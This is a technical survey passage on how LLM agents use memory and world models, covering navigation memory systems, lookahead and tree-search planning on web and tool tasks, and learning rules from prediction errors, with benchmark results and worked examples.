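A shorter record can keep recent images and summarise the rest. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, did this with two small 8-billion-parameter models. One describes what the camera sees, and the other decides where to go. The agent keeps its last eight images in full. After every eight new images, the describing model writes a summary linked to the stretch of path it covers, and it merges every five summaries into a shorter one. The describing model never sees the instruction, so its summaries stick to layouts and landmarks, and the other model judges progress. Alongside this "temporal memory", the agent keeps a list of the instruction's steps and a floor map of free and blocked space.

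Peng and colleagues tested the summaries by removing them, which left the deciding model with only the last eight images. Success fell from 26.3 to 19.0 percent, and the average path grew from 16.9 to 39.1 metres. Because the agent walked further, it came near the goal more often, and oracle success rose from 32.8 to 47.5 percent. But it stopped there in only 40 percent of those cases, compared with 80 percent with the summaries. This suggests that a navigator needs its history partly to recognise that it has arrived.

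The summaries also saved computation, because shorter walks need fewer decisions. Without them, the deciding model's input rose from 640,000 to 1,084,000 tokens per episode. HSGM, an earlier map-based system, used less than a third as many tokens overall as Peng and colleagues' system, even though it used about 23,000 input tokens per call and theirs used about 6,000 per step. HSGM called its model only about 12 times per episode, compared with 131 times for theirs.

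Adding the same temporal memory to an existing navigator, CA-Nav, shortened its average path from 27.8 to 23.5 metres but barely changed its success rate, which rose from 24.3 to 24.7 percent.

*C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) keeps a compact sketch of the route and has the model weigh whether the robot is still on one leg of the instruction or has begun the next. The agent completed 31 percent of 100 episodes with Qwen3-VL-8B and 44 percent with GPT-5.5. The record was the same in both cases, so the 13-point difference came from the backbone.

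### Maps and graphs of places

A map can hold a building's layout in a single picture. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GTA, which merges depth images into a 3D surface and draws it from above with a coordinate grid. The language model receives this picture and four ordinary views chosen from earlier frames. A program draws the map, which takes up one image in the input however far the robot has walked.

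A picture of walls and floors doesn't show which directions the agent has already tried without success. GTA also keeps a graph of visited places, counts the visits to each, and raises an alert if the agent returns to one place three times within six steps. On 100 episodes with GPT-5.1, a version that never turned back completed 31 percent. Going back to the last junction after an alert raised this to 37 percent, and also blocking the directions that had failed there raised it to 39 percent. The complete system, which also checks the model's predictions against what the agent sees next, completed 47 percent. On all 1,839 episodes, it completed 48.8 percent.

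In a graph of places, each node is somewhere the agent has been and each link is a route between two of them. *SpaceVLN* (Deng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also stores the floor, the region and the nearby landmarks at each node. It then converts the graph into a text list ordered around the agent's current position, accompanied by a drawn map. Using two Qwen3.5 models, the agent completed 53.3 percent of all 1,839 episodes. A graph like this grows with the number of places found, so standing still or crossing the same hallway again adds little to it.

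The agent must also recognise places it has already visited. In *HiMemVLN* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a frozen image encoder turns the view at each stop into 512 numbers, and a program compares them with those from earlier stops. If the similarity reaches a threshold, initially 0.85, the program treats the stop as a return to a known place. It then lists the directions that lead somewhere new as priorities in the model's input. A second record holds the general direction, the final landmark and the overall pattern of movement, which the model extracts from the instruction once at the start.

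Lyu and colleagues gave HiMemVLN a memory to prevent what they call "navigation amnesia", in which agents built on open models go in circles or drift away from the instruction. HiMemVLN completed 30 percent of 100 episodes, compared with 14 and 16 percent for two versions of an earlier system, Open-Nav. The memory probably accounts for only part of that gain, because HiMemVLN's backbone, Qwen2-VL-72B, could process images, while Open-Nav's two backbones worked from text descriptions. With a smaller multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, HiMemVLN completed 15 percent.

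### A score map that never becomes text

*SkillNav* (2026) keeps its spatial memory out of the prompt altogether. Its task is to find an object, such as a toilet or a plant, in an unfamiliar building. At each step, a multimodal model scores six directions from 0 to 10 for how likely they are to lead to the object. A program writes the scores onto a map and sends the robot in the direction with the highest score. What the robot has learned from its own movements enters as changes to these scores, in three forms:

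- Scaling multiplies a score. When a room looks thoroughly searched, the program lowers the directions inside it and raises those that lead out, up to a ceiling of 7.
- Boosting sets the area around a confirmed sighting of the object to 10, so that the robot does not forget it when the object leaves the camera's view.
- Overriding replaces the score outright. If the robot has barely moved for two steps, the program sets the directions that failed to 0 and forces the most open remaining one.

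The program always scales before boosting. If it boosted first, a scaling factor of 0.5 could cut the value of a confirmed sighting from 10 to 5, and the robot might walk away from the object it had just found.

This record adds nothing to the model's input. In a test on 1,000 episodes with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score changes raised SPL from 0.281 to 0.319 and reduced the share of runs that used up their 40 steps from 20.4 to 18.7 percent. Success rose only from 70.5 to 71.6 percent, which could be due to chance, so the main benefit was shorter paths. It is also not obvious how a score map could represent the third clause of an instruction, which an agent needs in R2R-CE but not in object search.

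| Record | How it is written | How it is read | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | A program appends each image and action | Whole, at every decision | Grows with every step; 57,700 tokens per decision in the HAM-VLN test |
| Compressed history | A model summarises older images | Whole, with the latest images | Grows slowly; about 6,000 tokens per step for Peng and colleagues |
| Map image | A program draws it from depth images | As a picture | One image |
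| Graph of places with notes | A program adds places; a model may add notes | As a text list, or by searching for relevant places | Grows with the places listed; 17,900 tokens per decision in HAM-VLN, which limits them to five |
| Score map | A program changes the scores of directions | The highest score sets the direction; no text | None |

### One step of HAM-VLN

HAM-VLN combines a graph of places with notes that the language model writes as it goes. At each waypoint, where the robot stops to look around and decide what to do next, the system first records a panorama, the distance to each visible surface and the robot's position. It also keeps an ordered list of the instruction's parts, and the first unfinished part is the current subgoal.

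Next, a small model on the local machine searches the graph for places that bear on that subgoal. It scores each place $p$ at waypoint $t$ as

$$s_t(p) = \mathrm{rel}(q_t, p) + 0.3 \times 0.85^{\,t-\tau(p)} + 0.3\,\mathrm{sal}(p)$$

The first term measures how closely the place's description matches the subgoal $q_t$. The second favours recent visits, where $\tau(p)$ is the waypoint at which the robot was last there. The third favours places with landmarks and many objects. A place visited one waypoint ago gets 0.255 for recency and one visited five waypoints ago gets 0.133, so the older place ranks higher if its description matches the subgoal better by more than about 0.12, other things being equal. The system takes the three best places, adds their neighbours and those of the current place, and keeps no more than five. It writes these out as text, with their objects, positions relative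 to the robot, links to one another and any notes about failures.

The language model then receives the instruction, the panorama, the images from the latest waypoint, the progress list and this piece of the graph. In a single reply, it chooses a direction, an earlier waypoint to return to, or a stop, and gives the room type, the objects in view, its progress on the instruction and the reason for its choice. The memory therefore needs no additional call to the large model, although separate vision models locate the objects. If the reply names a direction, a smaller model marks the target in the image, and a controller converts the mark into a point on the floor and drives there.

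When the model turns back, the program attaches the model's reason to the places the robot is leaving. In one episode, the agent had rejected the kitchen as a stopping point and noted that it would return to the office and look for a hallway with a picture of an eye chart on the left wall. At a later junction the system retrieved the note, and the model picked the short hallway, passed the eye chart and stopped in the right place. The model can still go back to a place if a later subgoal calls for it, because the note is only advice and, unlike GTA's list of failed directions, does not lower the place's score or block the way. Over 100 episodes, the agent turned back 175 times in 1,288 decisions.

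Liu and colleagues ran the complete system and each reduced version three times on the same 100 episodes. The complete system averaged 61.0 percent success and an SPL of 0.481. It used 244,900 tokens per episode, 67 percent fewer than with the full history and about 35 percent fewer than with a history of three stops. Its success rate was only 3 points higher than with the three-stop history, and results varied by up to about 2 points between runs, so the evidence that the system saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it succeeds more often.

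Removing the failure notes cut success to 55.7 percent and SPL to 0.369. Removing all three ways of using the graph (recent visits, matching descriptions and failure notes) cut success to 50.7 percent. An agent with no graph and only the latest stop in its input did about as well, at 51.7 percent, so the graph was useful only when the system could find the relevant part of it.

HAM-VLN reached 61.0 percent, and the best earlier untrained system in Liu and colleagues' comparison reached 38.3 percent. But they took the earlier results from papers that used other models, so the gap combines the effects of the memory and the backbone model.

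### AgenticNav: looking back as a tool

In *AgenticNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model decides when to look something up. At each step, it receives the instruction, the current camera views, a map image with numbered past stops, and the reasons and actions from the last six moves. It can then call any of four tools, which measure the distance to a chosen point in an image, retrieve a stored picture from one of the numbered stops, send the robot towards a chosen point, or end the episode.

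If the sofa comes into view, the model can query a point on the floor beside it, find that the point is 4.2 metres away, and keep going. To check whether the room behind it was the kitchen, it can retrieve the picture from that stop, which adds one image to the input. When the model chooses where to move, a program checks a strip of floor as wide as the robot and makes the model choose again if something is in the way. The model must give a written reason for every movement, which becomes part of the text history. All past pictures drop out of the input at the next step.

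Li and colleagues compared AgenticNav with SmartWay, in which a trained network proposes a few places to go and the language model picks one. They ran both systems with the same backbones on the same 100 episodes:

| Backbone | SmartWay success | AgenticNav success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 76% |

The newer Gemini model added 18 points to AgenticNav and only 2 to SmartWay. A better model may help little if the agent can choose only among places that another network has proposed.

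The comparison changes the tools, the choice of movements and the memory together. The effect of memory is clearer in tests that removed one part at a time, all with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without the recall tool, success fell from 76 to 64 percent, while oracle success barely moved, from 78 to 77. As with Peng and colleagues' agent without summaries, the agent still came near the goal but more often failed to stop there. Keeping every past image in the input, instead of recalling some on demand, gave 66 percent. Removing the map image gave 70 percent, a difference of six episodes that could be chance. Removing the distance tool, which is not part of the memory, lowered success the most, to 60 percent.

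### Recording progress through the instruction

These systems differ in how they record which parts of an instruction are done. HAM-VLN, GTA and Peng and colleagues' agent keep an explicit list, while AgenticNav keeps only the reasons for recent moves. In AgenticNav's ablation, success was higher with the reasons than without them (63 percent) or with a structured record of completed clauses, current subgoal and stopping condition in their place (64 percent). Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong entry in a checklist keeps affecting later decisions, while a list of reasons is less likely to pass on a wrong judgment. They did not test this explanation directly, but false entries are a known danger in any stored memory.

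GTA's experiment tests something slightly different, because GTA logs its reasoning with or without a checklist. Removing the checklist, along with the alerts and the description of the agent's position, lowered success from 47.2 to 45.0 percent, a difference of 4 episodes out of 180. Oracle success fell further, from 56.7 to 48.3 percent. A checklist may therefore help an agent that also logs its reasoning, but the evidence is thin.

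An agent can also reach the goal without following the instruction closely, which success rate does not measure. Peng and colleagues reversed the first turn in the instructions for 82 episodes, so that "left" became "right". AwareVLN, a model trained for navigation, followed the original instruction in 91.5 percent of episodes and the reversed one in 43.9 percent. Their own agent followed the original in 82.9 percent and the reversed one in 70.7 percent. AwareVLN completes far more R2R-CE episodes than their agent, but it seems to rely more on where routes usually go.

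### Results on physical robots

HAM-VLN and SkillNav have results only from simulation. Of the others, AgenticNav has the most detailed robot test, with 35 episodes in a laboratory, an office and an outdoor plaza, on a four-legged robot and a wheeled one. With GPT-5.5, it completed 54.3 percent of the episodes using four camera views and 37.1 percent using a single view. SmartWay completed 22.9 percent.

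GTA completed 40 to 42 percent of its trials on a wheeled, a four-legged and a flying robot, while two trained systems completed 16 and 20 percent. In a test with 20 instructions on a four-legged robot with wheels, HiMemVLN completed 32 percent and Open-Nav completed 18 percent. Rates from different teams are not comparable, since each team chose its own rooms, routes and instructions.

Peng and colleagues tested their untrained agent against AwareVLN on a four-legged robot in a corridor and an office. In simulation, AwareVLN had a success rate of 64.7 percent, against 26.3 percent for their agent. On the robot, their agent succeeded more often and stopped closer to the goal in both places. Training on simulated routes may have fitted AwareVLN to the scanned buildings more than to navigation in general, though two locations are limited evidence for this.

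## Using predictions to choose an action

An agent that knows where it is and what remains to be done can use a world model to compare the likely results of several moves before it makes any of them. This comparison matters most when a move is hard to undo. For example, a web agent that presses "Place order" may have spent someone's money, while a robot that enters the wrong corridor can turn around.

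### The lookahead loop

Suppose a shopper has ordered a lamp, a rug and a clock, and asks an agent to cancel only the lamp. The order page has three controls that might help: "Cancel order", "Edit items" and "Contact seller". An agent that uses lookahead works through these steps:

1. It proposes several candidate actions, often by sampling the language model's answer to one prompt several times. Here the candidates are clicks on the three controls.
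2. The world model predicts the result of each. "Cancel order" cancels all three items, "Edit items" opens a list with a remove button beside each item, and "Contact seller" opens a blank message.
3. A judge, which may be the same language model with a different prompt, scores each predicted result against the goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, a click on "Edit items".
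5. It reads the real page that follows, adds it to the history and returns to the first step.

With $K$ candidates $a^1, \dots, a^K$, predicted observations $\hat{o}^1, \dots, \hat{o}^K$ and a judge $V$ that scores an observation against the goal $g$, the choice is

$$a_t = a^{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i V(\hat{o}^i, g)$$

where arg max picks out the candidate with the highest score.

Any of the first three steps can go wrong. If the model never proposes "Edit items", the judge has only poor actions to choose from. The agent may lose the rug and the clock if the world model wrongly predicts that "Cancel order" will first prompt for which items to cancel, or if the judge treats "order cancelled" as success. The fifth step limits the damage because the agent plans again from a real page each time, but it can't restore a cancelled order.

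### Lookahead on websites

Two systems from late 2024 applied this loop to web tasks. Chae and colleagues trained a world model to describe in words only what an action changes, and used a value function to score the descriptions. WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, prompted a general language model to simulate the outcomes, so it needed no training. Li and colleagues report in their survey of text world models that the trained system competed with agents that search through many sequences of actions, at much lower cost. WebDreamer's results got worse as it looked further ahead.

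A later comparison found that WebDreamer's advantage varied a good deal. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt WebDreamer with a one-step horizon and compared it with ReAct, which acts without simulating anything. Both agents used the model Qwen3-VL-Plus. Each completed 22.7 percent of 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, which has working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. On 300 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer completed 14.7 percent and ReAct 12.7 percent. With a different model, GLM-4.5V, WebDreamer completed 33.9 percent of the 56 classified-ads tasks and ReAct 21.4 percent.

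R-WoM, by Mei and colleagues, retrieves outside knowledge for the simulator to use in its predictions. Shen and colleagues describe this as a remedy for invented details and out-of-date training data. In the lamp example, a help page might state that "Cancel order" always applies to the whole order, which a model can't work out from the button's label. Retrieval only helps where someone has written down how the site behaves.

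### Revising a poor set of candidates

If all the candidate actions are bad, an agent that picks the best one still takes a bad action. Shen and colleagues' own system, WAC, sends the candidates back for revision instead. Before the agent proposes any actions, a language model decides whether the agent needs advice from the world model. If so, the world model suggests in plain language what to do next. The agent then samples several actions, a filter removes the unreasonable ones, and the world model predicts one step ahead for each of the rest.

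In WAC, a judge model answers a fixed set of questions about each prediction, and a program converts the answers into a score of 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial completion or 1 for completion of the task. If at least one score reaches a set threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise, the action model receives the rejected actions with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones. The best of the old candidates stay in the pool, so a revision can't lose a fairly good action. Song and Cai's HYBRID-WM also sends an action back for revision, but it does so when two predictions disagree rather than when the predicted result looks bad.

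After a fixed number of rounds, WAC carries out the highest-scoring action it has found, even if that score is still below the threshold, because it has no option to stop without acting. For a click that can't be undone, stopping to ask the user would be safer.

WAC completed 24.5 percent of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, about four more tasks than either ReAct or WebDreamer. On the live websites it completed 16.0 percent. Shen and colleagues also added WAC's parts one at a time on the 56 classified-ads tasks. Success rose from 32.1 percent for WebDreamer to 33.9 with revision and 35.7 with the world model's advice as well, or one extra task for each part. Chance could easily produce differences this small. A version that began with a single candidate action and revised it also reached 35.7 percent, so sampling several actions at the start may be unnecessary when the agent can revise.

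### Telling rival actions apart

A prediction can be mostly correct and still not help the agent choose an action. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model that copies the current page can predict nearly every word correctly for all three controls on the order page. The judge would then receive three almost identical predictions.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict how the outcomes of different actions on the same page differ. Its data come from recorded sessions in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Some sessions reached the same page but took different actions there, so the recordings show what each action led to. Merging the repeated pages gave 7,730 such decision points and 30,920 training pairs.

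In each training example, the world model, Qwen3-8B, receives the task, the history, the current page and one action, and writes a free-form prediction. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prediction and tries to pick the page the action led to from two real pages shown in random order. The other page is the one a rival action led to. The second model doesn't see the action or the current page, so it can reliably pick the right page only if the prediction contains the detail that separates the two. The world model gets a reward of 1 if the second model picks correctly, and it can get a smaller reward for following the required format.

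The new model's predictions led to the right page 80.8 percent of the time on decision points that weren't in its training data, while guessing would give 50 percent. WebDreamer's trained 7-billion-parameter version reached 74.5 percent, and a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same data to reproduce the full page outline scored 47.8 percent. The new model's predictions averaged 92 tokens, compared with 413 for WebWorld-8B, an earlier model that writes out page outlines.

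In one example, a click opened a menu of forums on a page for submitting a post. The new model predicted an open menu, while WebDreamer predicted that the form would be submitted. An agent that relied on WebDreamer's prediction might avoid a harmless click, or conclude that it had already posted.

The paper also tested the predictions inside a working agent, with GPT-4o both proposing and choosing the actions on a set of WebArena tasks:

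| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Propose one action and take it | 13.9% |
| Propose five actions and rank them without predictions | 21.8% |
| Propose five actions and rank them with predictions | 28.5% |

More than half of the total gain came just from considering five actions. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed the entire gain to the world model.

In a separate test, a ranking model had to put the best of five recorded actions first. A frozen Qwen2.5-7B did so 42.8 percent of the time without predictions and 54.7 percent with them. After training on examples of good and bad choices, a ranker with predictions reached 72.7 percent. But WebArbiter, a ranker of the same size that learned to reason about the actions and received no predictions, reached 74.6 percent. Better judgment about actions can therefore provide some of the same benefit as predicting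 their results.

### How far ahead to look

One-step lookahead misses actions that help only later. For example, the judge may give a low score to opening a settings page, even if the setting the task needs is two clicks beyond it. A longer rollout would show this, but each extra step can add an error and multiplies the number of predictions.

If each predicted step is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, a ten-step rollout is fully correct only about 60 percent of the time. To keep that chance at 90 percent, the agent could look only two steps ahead. Looking ten steps ahead with the same reliability would require about 99 percent accuracy per step.

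The cost grows faster still. If the agent considers four actions at every predicted state, it must simulate 4 steps at depth one, 4 + 16 at depth two, and so on:

| Depth | Steps to simulate | Chance that one rollout is right throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 90% |
| 3 | 84 | 86% |
| 5 | 1,364 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 60% |

Long and colleagues found that one terminal prediction by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.04 and took 26 seconds. At those rates, predicting to depth three would cost about $3.40 for every real action and take 36 minutes if the calls ran one after another. Proposing and scoring would add to both the cost and the time.

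Considering more candidate actions also gives the simulator more chances to wrongly predict success. Suppose none of the candidates would help, and the simulator has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly predicting success for each. The chance that at least one looks successful is 23 percent with five candidates and 64 percent with twenty. Because the agent picks the action with the highest score, it will tend to pick one whose success was wrongly predicted.

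### Tree search

Tree search spends predictions unevenly to keep the cost down. RAP, which Hao and colleagues published in 2023, uses one language model to propose actions and predict their results, and organises them with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of predicted states over many rounds. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds a new state at the end, estimates how good that state is, and passes the estimate back to every action on the branch. A common rule for choosing which action $a$ to follow from state $s$ is to take the one with the highest value of

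$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate so far for action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. An action tried eight times, with an average of 0.6, scores 1.14. An action tried twice, with an average of 0.5, scores 1.57, so the search tries the second action next.

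RAP's estimates combine the probability the model assigns to an action, its confidence in the predicted state, and its own assessment of whether the step helps. Li and colleagues report that on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, a 33-billion-parameter model using RAP beat GPT-4 using step-by-step reasoning.

Blocksworld has a few fixed rules, which makes its states much easier to predict than web pages. A program can predict states even more reliably. Li and colleagues describe a system that translates a game's rules into Python and runs tree search on the program. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested. Deep search makes most sense when each predicted step is nearly certain to be right.

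### LWM-Planner and its facts

When an agent predicts badly because it lacks a particular piece of information, giving it that information can help more than searching further. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) presents LWM-Planner, which combines a fixed-depth search with short facts that the agent learns from earlier episodes.

The clearest test is a text version of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in some tiles. The agent finds out where a hole is by falling into it, which ends the episode. On one 4-by-4 board, ReAct never reached the goal in 83 episodes and kept falling into the hole directly below the start. LWM-Planner fell in four times, reached the goal on its fifth attempt and soon took the shortest path every time. Reflexion reached the goal after the same number of steps but later fell into a hole that its own written advice had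 covered. LWM-Planner's facts were more precise, such as "(1,0) is a hole."

At each real step, the language model proposes up to four actions. For each, it predicts the next observation $o'$, the immediate reward $r'$ and whether the episode has ended. It then repeats the process from each predicted state to a depth of three, and estimates the value of the states at the end. The facts and the recent history are part of the input to every call. The value of an action is

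$$Q(o_t, a) = r' - \lambda_{\text{step}} + \gamma \hat{V}(o')$$

where $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is a small penalty for each step, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\hat{V}(o')$ is the estimated value of what follows.

For example, with a penalty of 0.05 and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, moving down from the start is worth 0 − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.40 if the model expects ice at (1,0) and gives that tile a value of 0.5. With the fact in its input, the model predicts a fall, a reward of −1 and the end of the episode, so the same search procedure gives the move a value of −1 − 0.05 = −1.05.

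A false fact would bias every later prediction in the same way, so Holt and colleagues test new facts before storing them. After an episode, the language model lists new facts that would have helped it predict what happened. The system repeats the episode's predictions with each fact added to the input, and keeps the fact only if the prediction error falls. If the next episode contradicts the fact, the system discards it.

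This check uses the same episode that suggested the fact, so a coincidence in that episode can pass. Holt and colleagues also tried planting false facts in a recording that ended with a fall at (0,2). The filter accepted "(0,2) is a hole" and rejected claims that the tile was safe or the goal, along with the irrelevant "The sky is blue." But that test used only one recording and a stricter version of the filter than the one the agent runs.

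Facts and search contribute different things. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, Holt and colleagues compared LWM-Planner with ReAct and with a ReAct agent that had the same fact-learning procedure but no search. The agents attempted each task repeatedly, and the return adds up the rewards from those attempts:

| Agent | Tasks completed at least once | Average return | Tokens in a 300-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
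| ReAct | 100% | 5.0 | 35,530 |
| ReAct with facts | 98.5% | 8.5 | 74,419 |
| LWM-Planner | 91.8% | 10.4 | 827,931 |

The facts raised the return by 3.5 points and roughly doubled token use. Adding search raised the return by another 1.9 points, but it used eleven times as many tokens as the facts alone, and the agent completed fewer tasks. On CrafterMini, a small game about collecting materials and making tools, facts alone did as well as facts with search.

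On the frozen lake, Holt and colleagues tested Tree-of-Thought, which searches without learning anything between episodes. Looking five steps ahead instead of one raised its token use from about 500 to 4,900 per action and left its score almost unchanged, well below zero. Searching further ahead doesn't help a planner avoid the holes if it doesn't know where they are.

No single depth worked best on every task. With four candidates per step, depth three earned a return of 32 on the frozen lake and depth one earned 6. On CrafterMini, depth one did better, earning 294 to depth three's 119. Scores varied so much between runs that neither comparison is reliable. Holt and colleagues kept the depth fixed during each run and suggest adjusting it to the difficulty of the task or the agent's uncertainty. Imagine-then-Plan adapts how far it looks ahead.

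### When to follow the simulator

Lookahead improves an agent only if it changes some of the agent's decisions and enough of those changes are right. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons, one of which is correct. Without lookahead, it picks the correct one 70 percent of the time. A simulator and judge together identify the correct one 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of the agent's.

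The two can disagree in two ways. The agent is right and the simulator wrong in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent. When they disagree, the chance that the simulator is right is

$$\frac{0.24}{0.14 + 0.24} \approx 0.63$$

so the agent should switch. Now let the agent be right 90 percent of the time, with the same simulator. The two kinds of disagreement happen in 18 and 8 percent of cases, and the simulator is right in only 0.08/0.26, or 31 percent, of them. An agent that followed it every time would fall from 90 percent accuracy to 80.

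In practice the errors are rarely independent, especially if one language model both proposes the actions and predicts the results. Dependence changes the 63 and the 31, but however the errors overlap, the share of cases in which only the simulator is right exceeds the share in which only the agent is right by exactly the difference in their accuracies, which is 10 points in the first example. An agent that must always follow one or the other should therefore still follow the more accurate one. It can do better if it can tell which to trust in a particular case, since a simulator may predict menus reliably but search results poorly.

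The calculation also implies that a simulator can lose its value without getting any worse, because the agent's own model has improved.

### Planning tool calls

An experiment with software tools in *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) fits that pattern. Each of its 24 tasks involved two or three tool servers that used the Model Context Protocol. The agent proposed a call, received a simulated response and continued until it had a complete plan. It then made the real calls in order without revising the plan. One version planned a single sequence of calls, and another used tree search. The comparison agent, ReAct, made real calls from the start.

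The language model o4-mini assigned most of the grades. With gpt-oss-120b as planner, the plain agent scored 36.1 overall, and five of the six simulating agents beat it, the best with 44.8. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner, the plain agent scored 56.6 and the best simulating agent 52.1. The simulating agents thus lost their advantage with the stronger planner, but their fixed plans may be as much the cause as the simulator, because they committed to a plan before seeing any real response, while the plain agent could react to each one.

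Even with the weaker planner, the gain came from choosing better tools and inputs. The plain agent scored 46.8 on fulfilling the user's request, while the simulating agents scored between 31.4 and 38.5.

Simulation reduced the number of real calls per task from about 30 for Claude's plain agent to between 1 and 8 for its simulating agents. Ganapavarapu and Patel therefore propose a further measure, execution quality, which rewards successful calls and penalises extra ones. When they include it in the overall score, most of the simulating agents score higher than Claude's plain agent. But an agent can also score well on execution quality by doing too little. The agent with the top score on this measure made about one call per task and fulfilled fewer of the requests than the plain agent.

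The simulating agents made fewer real calls but used more computation. With gpt-oss-120b, they used between 83,000 and 302,000 tokens per task, compared with about 50,000 for the plain agent. The extra computation could still be worthwhile if each real call costs money or changes something important. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or delete data to future work, so their experiment doesn't cover the calls for which simulation would be most valuable.

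For such calls, an agent can use simulation to narrow the options and real observations to make the final decision. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) builds this into the planner by storing observed and predicted facts separately. Predicted facts can only rule out plans. If the agent is unsure whether a condition holds, it checks the environment, and it commits to a plan only when observed facts cover the conditions the plan needs. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the method's success rates were competitive with those of strong language-model agents, and it needed fewer rounds of replanning.

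In the lamp example, a simulator could rule out "Contact seller" as too slow. The agent would open the help page and read what "Cancel order" does before pressing any button that changes the order.

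## Comparing predictions with outcomes and correcting the model

After an agent acts, it can compare the observation its world model predicted with the one the environment returned. Any difference is information that the agent's frozen weights did not supply. To benefit from that information later, the agent has to write down a lesson and include it in the model's later input.

Finding out why a prediction failed is harder than detecting that it failed. Suppose the world model predicts that "clean mug with sink" will leave the mug clean, but the environment returns "Nothing happens." The tap may be off, the agent may be too far from the sink, or it may not be holding the mug. If the agent picks the wrong explanation, it will store a false rule and apply it to other sinks.

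### One step of WorldEvolver

Zhang and colleagues built a system called WorldEvolver around this comparison. The agent and the world model are the same frozen language model with different prompts, and the world model draws evidence from two memories that start empty. The episodic memory holds past transitions, each consisting of an observation, the agent's action and the next observation. The semantic memory holds rules in plain English, each with a score.

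Suppose the agent is looking for an apple. One step goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an action, "open fridge 1".
2. A program searches the episodic memory for the five transitions whose actions are most similar to the draft.
3. The world model reads the history, the draft, the five transitions and the rules. It predicts that the fridge is open and holds an apple.
4. A program computes a confidence score for the prediction. The agent receives the prediction only if the score reaches a threshold.
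5. The agent chooses again, with the prediction in its input if it passed, and this second choice is final.
6. If the final action differs from the draft, the world model makes a new prediction for the final action.
7. The agent carries out the action, and a program adds the new transition to the episodic memory.
8. The system compares the latest prediction with the real observation and updates the rules.

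The lookahead planners in the previous section compared the predicted results of several candidates. WorldEvolver predicts the result of only one, so the prediction serves as a check on the agent's first idea. The extra prediction in step 6 is for learning. Without it, if the agent drafted "open fridge 1" but then opened a cabinet, comparing the fridge prediction with the cabinet's contents would produce a meaningless mismatch.

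The program measures how similar two actions are by applying HYBRID-WM's agreement ratio to their words. "Open fridge 1" and "open cabinet 1" share two of four distinct words, which gives 0.5. "Open fridge 1" and "go to fridge 1" share two of five, which gives 0.4. The search ignores the description of the room, which is long and changes little from step to step. This search ranked the right transition first 78 percent of the time on ALFWorld, compared with 53 percent for a search that also matched the description. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 69 and 65 percent.

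Because the score doesn't depend on the room and the memory persists from one task to the next, "open fridge 1" from a different kitchen gets a perfect score of 1. The stored transition includes the observation before the action, but the world model has to infer from it that the kitchens differ.

### The fridge that held no apple

Suppose the world model predicts "The fridge 1 is open. In the fridge 1, you see an apple 1." The agent opens the fridge and reads that it is open and empty. The system compares facts instead of wording, so a language model first turns both texts into triples of subject, relation and object:

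| Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|
| (fridge 1, is, open) | (fridge 1, is, open) |
| (apple 1, in, fridge 1) | |

The two sets differ in the triple that puts the apple in the fridge, so the language model, now prompted as a critic, reads the case and proposes rules. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish limits the critic to rules about what an action leaves unchanged, and these must apply to the environment in general, not to one particular object. Their sample rule is "Examining an object does not move it." For the fridge, the critic might write "Opening a container does not put objects into it", or it might return no rule.

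WorldEvolver gives each new rule a score of 1 and prompts its world model to treat every rule as a constraint. It uses a rule as soon as the critic has written it, whereas LWM-Planner, by Holt and colleagues, checks that a new fact reduces the prediction error before using it.

The container rule is true but would hardly help an agent find an apple. The world model predicted the fridge's contents from general knowledge of fridges, and it was wrong about the state of this kitchen, not about how opening works. The useful fact, that fridge 1 is empty, is already in the agent's history and the episodic memory.

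The restriction to unchanged facts does more harm with other mistakes. Suppose a switch turns off two lamps and the world model predicted that it would turn off only one. The prediction missed a change, so the prompt asks for no rule. In the kitchen with the awkward tap, the world model predicted that the mug would become clean, but the agent observed that it stayed dirty. Here the prompt asks for a rule such as "Cleaning a mug with a sink does not make it clean", which leaves out the tap and could steer the agent away from an action it needs to finish the chore.

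### How long a false rule lasts

A rule's score $e$ changes when a later observation supports or contradicts it:

$$e \leftarrow e \pm \frac{1}{|M_S|}$$

where $|M_S|$ is the number of rules in the semantic memory. The world model receives only rules with scores above zero.

Suppose the false rule about sinks is one of five, and the agent moves on to kitchens with ordinary taps. Each clean mug contradicts the rule and takes 0.2 off its score, so the rule drops out after five contradictions. If the memory holds fifty rules, each contradiction takes off only 0.02, and the rule drops out after fifty. Both counts assume that the number of rules stays fixed. If the memory gains one rule between contradictions, they rise to eight and eighty-six.

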